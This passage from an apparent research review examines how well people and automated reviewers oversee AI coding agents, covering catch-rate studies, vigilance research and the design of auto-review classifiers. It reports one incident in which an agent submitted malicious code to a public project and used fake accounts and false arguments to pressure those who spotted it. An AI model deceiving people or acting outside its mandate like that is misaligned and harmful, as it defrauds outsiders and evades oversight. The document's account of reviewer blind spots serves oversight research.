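While one agent works alone for time *N*, the supervisor has time for *N*/*I* interactions with others, so the fan-out is *N*/*I* + 1, counting the original agent. If each step takes half a minute, an interval of 20 steps lasts 10 minutes, and with 2-minute checks the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The supervisor then checks all six agents every 12 minutes, with no break between checks.

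The fan-out rises slowly as agents become more reliable. If the error rate fell to a quarter of its current value, the best interval would double to 40 steps and the fan-out would rise to 11. Faster agents would reduce the fan-out, although the supervisor would be overseeing just as much work. If a step took six seconds, 20 steps would last only 2 minutes and the fan-out would be 2.

The interaction time must also include time to remember what an agent was doing. If that adds a minute to each 2-minute check, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. Participants in the first Microsoft study struggled to remember this when they returned to the standard trace.

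The formula also assumes that agents need attention one at a time. In practice, several may raise alerts at once, and all but one have to wait. A standard queueing model can estimate the effect. In the table, the times still average 10 minutes alone and 2 minutes per interaction, but both vary at random.

| Agents | Alerts that arrive while the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor responds |
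|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.3 min |
| 3 | 32% | 0.8 min |
| 4 | 47% | 1.3 min |
| 6 | 72% | 2.8 min |

A supervisor who needs to respond within a minute on average can therefore watch three agents, half the number the simple formula gives. Waits get longer when one fault triggers several alerts at once. If a shared server fails and all six agents raise an alert together, the last agent waits 10 minutes.

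The danger of a wait depends on whether the agent keeps acting. An agent held at an approval prompt loses only time, but under live monitoring it continues working. At half a minute per step, it takes five or six more steps during an average wait of 2.8 minutes. That is longer than many of the recovery gaps Zhao and colleagues measured, and a single step can be irreversible. One person can safely run many agents in parallel only if the software holds their irreversible actions until that person is free.

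There is less evidence on how well people supervise several tasks at once than on how the arithmetic works. In the first Microsoft study, every participant ran three tasks at once and no comparison group supervised one task at a time, so the study can't show how many of the wrong results came from divided attention.

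## How often do people catch an agent's errors?

A supervisor with plenty of time can still let an error through. To catch it, they have to look at the evidence, recognise the problem and act before the harm occurs. In the branch case, this means reading the delete command, realising that it applies to the team's server and refusing it before it runs. The catch rate is the product of three probabilities:

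catch rate = P(looks) × P(recognises, having looked) × P(acts in time, having recognised)

A supervisor who succeeds at each of three steps 80% of the time catches only 51% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The right fix depends on which step fails. A clearer display may help a supervisor who reads a command but misunderstands it, but not one who clicks "allow" without reading. Most experiments record only the final decision, so their results don't always show which of these happened.

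### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment is one Anthropic published in August 2026, whose main result appeared in the discussion of alert thresholds. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered approval prompts while working in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

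The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped any command refused by either the tester or the reviewer would have caught 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone. If testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed. They refused six, which suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to catch.

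Testers in this experiment could easily act in time, because the prompt paused the command until they responded and they could refuse it with one click. Those who failed to stop it must therefore have either not looked at the command or not recognised the danger. The results don't show which, but the commands were clearly dangerous, so many testers probably never read them properly.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat. The decline may reflect approval fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show whether the same person gets worse, although the first might make them more alert.

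The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured, which is a strength of the design because people who expect a dangerous command will look for it. But they weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving the wrong deletion and might reasonably have assumed that the study's files were disposable. Developers could lose a month's work from the same mistake, so they may catch more than 13.6% in their own work, but the experiment can't show how many more.

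With this many testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is how closely the testers resemble real users. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did well, and it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the reviewer in this test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Defects that pass the tests

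A supervisor can recognize a dangerous command by reading it, but faulty code can look right until someone runs it on an input that exposes the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks. For each programmer, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two and code that visibly failed in two. A silent defect broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks. A visible failure made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem.

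Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, so they knew that passing code could still be wrong.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. There is no comparable rate for the visible failures, because nobody could move on without passing the checks. The researchers say only that participants readily identified these failures.

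The researchers could separate the three steps because they recorded each participant's messages, tests and edits. In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, but the function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check the code", would probably not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would be reasonable, but it would also miss the defect because the function handled cancellations correctly. A participant could expose the defect by entering a $40 charge and a $40 refund for the same member, which would give a total of $40 instead of zero.

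The researchers' counts show how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Furthest point reached | Silent defects | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | Looking |
| Added only generic checks | 23 | Looking |
| Tested a real risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Looking |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | Recognising |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Acting |
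| Fixed the defect | 28 | None |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants produced such evidence in 35 of the 71 cases, recognised the defect in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26, or 37% of all cases. They fixed two more defects without such evidence, which brings the total catch rate to 39%.

Being active therefore doesn't ensure that a participant looks at the evidence. Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so a company that counted only whether people had checked would find almost nothing wrong. However, some of the failures in the first three rows may be failures of recognition, because a participant who read the faulty line and thought it was correct would leave no record of having looked at it.

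Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught it, averaging 4.1 when they had and 3.5 when they hadn't. They also spent longer on the tasks where they recognised the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. But fixing a defect takes time too, so this doesn't prove that longer checking would have caught more.

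The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. Only one participant in 12 caught the defect that merged two classes in the same room when one began exactly as the other ended, although participants spent more time on that task. The combined catch rate was 22% for the three hardest defects and 57% for the three easiest. The tasks were also short, and a reviewer would have many more places to look in a large codebase.

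### Stopping an agent without spotting the problem

A supervisor can sometimes prevent harm without recognising it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from a study using 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, or dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone. In the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI offered at the time. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

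Tang and colleagues write that people supervising an agent were less likely than people working alone to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. In their detailed results, however, the avoidance rate was higher under supervision in only ten tasks. It was lower in two, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation either way. Averaged over the 16 tasks, the rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising an agent. Because the comparison is with people working alone, it doesn't show how much safer supervision made the agent.

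Much of the avoidance may be due to the agent rather than the supervisor. In tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, the supervisor's judgement mattered mainly in those five tasks, where the average avoidance rate was 54% for people supervising the agent and 33% for people working alone.

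Participants also avoided manipulations by ending tasks early, often when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The researchers counted this as avoidance even if the participant had not identified the trick. Participants reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs when supervising. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said.

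Stopping at the first surprise is reasonable when an error would be serious and trying again is easy. But it also ends runs that were going well, and the study doesn't measure how many useful tasks people gave up. Each result comes from only about 11 people. They all watched recordings of a 2025 agent on mock websites, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Still, the study shows that a catch rate can include errors the supervisor never noticed.

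### A catch outside the laboratory

People have also stopped a current agent from doing serious harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

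Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the code and posted a warning. The agent used two accounts to insist that he was wrong. Their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone," he said, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026). He checked again with a chatbot's help and stood by his warning. He also ran the code in an isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer then rejected the code.

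Two people completed the three steps. Demir looked at the code and recognised the danger, and the maintainer refused the change. They had time because a proposed change has no effect until the maintainer accepts it, just as a command held at an approval prompt doesn't run until someone approves it. Demir could also test the code without relying on the agent's explanations, which were false. If he had judged only by whose argument was more convincing, he might have withdrawn his warning.

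The institute's own staff were slower, although they had access to the agents' full records. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so staff did not discover them until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. They then stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

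We can't calculate a catch rate from this incident, because nobody knows how many similar submissions pass unnoticed. It shows that people can catch a capable agent that is trying to deceive them, although the project's safety depended partly on a stranger who happened to read the code.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of these results would not describe any real supervisor. Adding the silent defects to Anthropic's dangerous commands gives a catch rate of 15%, but only because Anthropic tested far more people. Giving the two studies equal weight produces 26%. The experiments asked people to do different things, under very different conditions:

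| Study | What counted as a catch | How common errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusing a dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing a silent defect | Two of six tasks, plus two visible failures | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Rejecting a wrong answer | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusing an unsafe request | Half of the requests | 45–76%, depending on the interface |
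| Tang and colleagues | Avoiding a manipulation, including by ending the task | One in every task | 85% |

People caught errors more often in the studies where errors were more common. Rare errors may well be harder to catch, but the table can't establish this, because the studies also differ in the difficulty of the errors, the people and their motives. For example, Anthropic paid its testers, who answered prompts as part of a coding study, while Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers whose only task was to approve or refuse requests.

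The studies also differ in who decides what counts as an error. A function that ignores refunds is wrong whatever the programmer thinks. But some participants in Yan's experiment may have wanted an action that the study counted as overreach, such as the call to the airport.

A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate. If one person refuses 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and another refuses 80% of both, only the first can tell them apart. Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a measure called *d*′:

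*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful actions refused) − *z*(share of harmless actions refused)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first person scores about 2.5, and the second scores zero, as someone guessing would.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the refusal rates give a *d*′ of about 1.3 with the conventional prompt (45% of unsafe requests and 8% of legitimate ones) and about 1.8 with the consequence ledger (76% and 14%). So the ledger group was both stricter and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. *d*′ can't be calculated for Anthropic's testers because no false alarm rate was published for that experiment. Real users of Claude Code refuse 3% of prompts, but that figure mixes harmful and harmless actions and comes from different people doing different work.

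### Conditions that favour detection

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of what helps than comparisons between studies, because the tasks and people are similar. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then completed three more. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed a real risk in the task, and they recognised the defect more often. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

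Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Participants also got unusually direct feedback. They learned soon afterwards whether each solution had worked, while a developer whose agent mishandles refunds may not hear about it for months.

Knowledge of the subject also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so people who often delegate to agents may be no better at checking the agents' work.

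A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This difference is only suggestive, because the 1 of 11 comes from just six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

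People may also think harder when an agent asks for their approval less often and on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that users read plans and form a view of them. It doesn't show that they catch 13 times as many errors, since a user can reject a sound plan because they want something different.

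A better display, such as the ledger or the redesigned traces described earlier, shows evidence from work the agent has already done. But many of the programmers who missed silent defects needed evidence that didn't exist yet, and had to think of a test to produce it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could list untested requirements and help users build tests for them, but they have not yet tried this.

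## Why do people miss errors they are asked to look for?

Anthropic's testers had a clearly dangerous command on the screen and could take as long as they liked to read it, yet 86% approved it. Psychologists had studied similar lapses in pilots, baggage screeners, and radar and chemical plant operators for decades before LLM agents existed. They found several causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

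### Watching for a long time

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied how long a radar operator could keep a good watch. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, people missed far more skips after the first half hour, and did no better for the rest of the session. A half-hour break fully restored their performance. A telephone message urging them to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them of a coming period with more skips made no difference.

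This decline in vigilance applies most directly to live monitoring, where a supervisor can miss a warning sign as the log scrolls past. An approval prompt, by contrast, stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between the brief signals in vigilance experiments and the X-ray images in cancer screening, which stay in view until the expert moves on. But people also miss things in images that remain visible, especially things that rarely appear.

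### Looking for something rare

When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Although the task involved images instead of commands, this is better evidence than the previous section's comparison of studies that rare errors are harder to catch. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

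People are much worse at detecting targets that are extremely rare. In a game where players searched luggage for 78 illegal items, they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same amount. The earlier false-alarm example assumed 10 harmful actions in 10,000, or 0.1%, which is below the 0.15% threshold.

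People who seldom find anything may miss errors because they stop searching sooner or because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The finding relies on people's reports of their own attention, and the rare target appeared in 10% of searches, so it may not hold for something as unusual as a dangerous command.

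### Relying on automation that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose system varied.

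When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness. A developer who hands work to an agent so they can do something else has to make the same decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself, sometimes despite visible evidence that the output is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested this with 80 students in another flight simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

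The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On another six events the aid recommended the wrong response, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although their instruments contradicted it. They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so knowing that a system makes mistakes was evidently not enough to make people check it.

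Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Going by the published averages, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If each error on those 12 had been twice as harmful as an error on the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good. An agent's rare mistakes could easily be twice as harmful as its routine ones.

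People can also trust a system too little. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it or turning it off. False alarms encourage disuse. In the earlier example, five out of six alerts were false even after two stages of checking, so a supervisor who dismissed every alert would usually be right. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The figure doesn't show why users chose this mode, which could be reasonable on a disposable machine.

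### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder. The argument concerned process plants and aircraft, and it runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, and has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, in few moves. One who is out of practice overshoots in both directions and can't easily tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault.
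3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching must act quickly on very little information.
4. Something unusual has probably gone wrong when the operator takes over, so they need more skill than normal just when they have less.
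5. Watching for failures is no easier. Attention fades after about half an hour, and nobody can check in real time a computer that decides faster and takes more into account. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, even if the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough.

The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would lack their skills. Many of the people who now supervise coding agents likewise learned to program without them.

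The point about lost skill applies fairly well to agents, but the point about time pressure applies only partly. A pilot can't stop a plane in mid-air to work out what is happening, but an agent can wait at an approval prompt while its supervisor does so. Bainbridge acknowledged that people are impressive problem solvers when they have time, but they still have to catch up with the work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could become "cognitively distant from the code they must review", a phrase that Mitchell and colleagues quote.

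Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. Similarly, an agent that does the typing could leave its supervisor more time to consider whether the goal makes sense.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

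Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This makes the approval rate much weaker evidence of reflexive approval, because careful users would approve those commands too.

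Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, of which two are dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first user reads everything and refuses both dangerous commands, along with 28 others where the user wants the work done differently. The second barely reads and refuses 30 more or less at random, so has a 3% chance of stopping each dangerous command. Both have a 97% approval rate. The rise from 93% is also ambiguous, since agents may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the mix of users and tasks may have changed.

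A plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list files, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users neglect the smaller requests. A fairer test would put the same mistake, such as deleting the remote branches, in a plan for some users and in an approval prompt for others, then compare how often each group rejected it.

Planted errors are the best evidence of carelessness, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate therefore says much more about attention than the 97% approval rate does. Where planting errors isn't practical, Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in how people review:

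- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review time doesn't rise with the complexity of the action. Someone who spends two seconds on a file listing and two seconds on a forty-line script probably hasn't read the script.
- The person disagrees with the agent less often as a session goes on.
- The person stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Each pattern also has an innocent explanation. A user may answer faster because they have learned what a familiar command does, or disagree less because the agent is doing more of what they want. The patterns are stronger evidence when they occur together, or when the same person also misses a planted error.

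### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that supervising an agent wears down the abilities it requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They attribute this to how developers build and deploy agents. Users have their own task to finish and must also judge whether each request is safe, while more text arrives than anyone could read. Users therefore fall back on rules of thumb, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and find it hard to switch to slower, more careful thinking mid-task. Because they seldom intervene, they lose track of the work and eventually lose the skill to judge it.

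Training could make the problem worse, even if nobody intends it to. Developers train and evaluate models partly on how users respond, and a tired user may approve anything that reads well. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. A model might also learn which failures users tend to overlook.

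The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading repeated requests | Reports from users and developers; the lower catch rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test | Vigilance and rare-target experiments |
| They lose track of the work | Interviews and self-reports | Aviation and process control |
| They lose the skill to judge it | Self-reports | Process operators; studies of people using AI to write or learn |
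| Training on their approvals makes agents more persuasive | No direct demonstration | Users prefer chatbots that flatter them |

The third step is central to the claim that the overseer degrades, but for agents it is mostly an inference. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that doesn't measure how well people catch errors. A direct test would measure the share of errors people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare the change with that of people who did the work by hand. The training loop is also a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

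One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This reply is only partly convincing. Programmers in the silent-defect experiment nearly doubled their catch rate after one round of feedback, so people can adapt quickly if they learn what they missed, but supervisors seldom find that out so soon.

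Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but are less optimistic than those who expect them to solve the problem. They point out that a person needs attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no display can make up for an exhausting session or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The experiment with the redesigned trace supports this view: people who accepted wrong answers felt more confident with the new interface.

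The last objection is that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. They also argue that some failures are unavoidable because different users want conflicting things from the same flexible system, and that training on human preferences can't replace supervision if the people expressing those preferences have stopped paying attention.

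### Remedies and their costs

Filtering out harmless requests should help by reducing fatigue and by making dangerous requests a larger share of what the supervisor sees. In the earlier example, harmful actions made up 0.1% of all actions but 17% of the alerts left after two stages of checking. If people detected dangerous commands as well as the players detected illegal items, they would catch 2.7 of the 10 harmful actions without the filter and 7.6 with it. Because the detection rates come from the players, these figures only illustrate how large the benefit could be.

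The available test with agents, Yan's experiment, is less encouraging. People who received fewer prompts were no better at rejecting the overreach they were asked about, though the session was probably too short for fatigue to matter. Filtering also means that nobody reviews the harmful actions the filter lets through. Skitka's results suggest that people with an aid stop looking for what it fails to flag, even when the evidence is in view.

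An interface can make approval slower or more demanding, but delay alone has a poor record of reducing missed errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, and forcing people to respond more slowly was among those that failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help either. Bainbridge observed that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

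Friction may work better if it makes people think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having supervisors record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or asking them what assumption their approval depends on. Recording a decision first would stop the agent's answer from anchoring the supervisor's, but it requires the supervisor to do part of the agent's work, so it suits a few important decisions better than every command. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and they may switch to a product that takes less effort.

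**Rotation and breaks.** Mackworth's experiment directly supports breaks, at least for continuous watching. Rotation takes more staff time, because each new supervisor has to learn what the agent has been doing. If that took 15 to 30 minutes, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, every half-hour watch would use 45 to 60 minutes of someone's time. A good summary or a paused agent would shorten the handover. Rotation makes most sense for long runs with serious consequences, and a short break with the agent paused may be enough for other runs.

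Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach basic behaviour, but no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so training also has to cover general strategies. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI, but they cite no trial of whether this improves people's supervision of agents. A developer who works by hand for half a day each week also gives up the agent's help for a tenth of their working time.

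**Planting test cases** is the remedy with the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from visual search. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test searches that always contained a T, and showing people where it was after they answered, raised detection in the ordinary searches. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment, which used a block of frequent targets, also improved detection but increased false alarms.

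When people searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter grew with how often it appeared in the tests, and eye tracking showed that their gaze was drawn to shapes resembling the letter tested more often. If a company planted only delete commands, its staff might therefore learn to notice deletions but still miss a data leak. The tests would have to vary, and feedback would help, since in the letter experiments it extended the benefit to the letter tested less often.

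Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the system, but the performance data are secret. Planted cases like these also take staff time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

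For agents, the number of tests needed could be a problem. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to plant about nine more for every 1,000 to raise the share to 1%, and 110 to match the 10% in the letter experiments. Filtering out harmless prompts first would reduce the number needed. Anthropic's experiment shows that such tests can be safe, but it measured attention and did not test whether planted commands improve it.

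Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if designers artificially raise its failure rate to keep them alert. Telling supervisors straight away that an error was planted should limit this loss of trust. Testing supervisors with planted errors also creates a record of each person's mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues warn an employer could use in performance reviews. Supervisors who know this may concentrate on spotting planted errors.

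## Can an automated reviewer take the human's place?

Developers can also give most of the reviewing to a second model, which doesn't get tired, instead of using breaks, friction and planted errors to make people review more carefully. Anthropic did this with auto mode, which became the default in Claude Code in August 2026. In the company's test, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. But anyone who read those commands could have seen the danger, and automated reviewers do much worse when an action is wrong only because it conflicts with what the user meant.

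### How auto mode reviews an action

The classifier doesn't review most read-only actions or most edits in the working folder. Developers can check those edits later through version control. The classifier also doesn't review actions covered by the user's own rules. According to Anthropic, however, auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, so those commands still go to the classifier.

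The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It doesn't receive tool results either, because they may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

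Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With tool calls alone, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier can't check where the agent got its facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID or invented it.

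The classifier applies hard and soft blocks. The user can't override a hard block, such as the one against sending secrets to outsiders, but can clear a soft block by naming the exact action. For example, under Anthropic's rules, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

The branch deletion would go through auto mode as follows:

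1. The agent lists the remote branches. This only reads information, so Claude Code allows it without review.
2. The agent requests a shell command to delete the branches that match its pattern. Unless a user's rule already covers the command, it goes to the classifier.
3. The classifier receives the request to "clean up old branches" and the delete command. It doesn't receive the list of branches or the agent's reasons for choosing them.
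4. The fast filter flags the command, and the slower check blocks it. Anthropic's reasons are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and the user may have meant only local branches.
5. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, usually with the name of the rule it broke. Claude Code also tells it to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. It could delete only local branches or ask the user.
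6. If the user replies with the names of two branches to delete from the server, the classifier can allow that deletion. The approval doesn't extend to other branches.

This is how Anthropic intends the system to work. In an outside test described below, most of the wrong branch deletions got through.

### How Codex differs

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent acts freely within those limits. When it asks to do something the sandbox forbids, OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. Deleting remote branches requires network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so that request would go to review. By default, requests go to the user, and users have to turn Auto-review on.

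| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | A request to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, tool calls and standing instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What happens after a refusal | The agent looks for a safer route | The agent takes a safer route or asks the user |
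| What happens after repeated refusals | Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | Codex ends the current turn |

Codex's reviewer has more facts, but also more text that could mislead it. For example, a list of branches and their owners could help it recognize a colleague's work, but it could also read a false claim that the colleague had agreed to the deletion.

According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent optimised to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

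Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and asked the user three times. Manual approval would have produced 720 prompts. But a 99% approval rate is no better evidence of careful review from a model than from a person. A more useful measure is the reviewer's refusal rate on synthetic cases of overreach, which was 90.3%.

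### Recognising danger but misreading permission

Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that in most of them it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. In one example, it treated the user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

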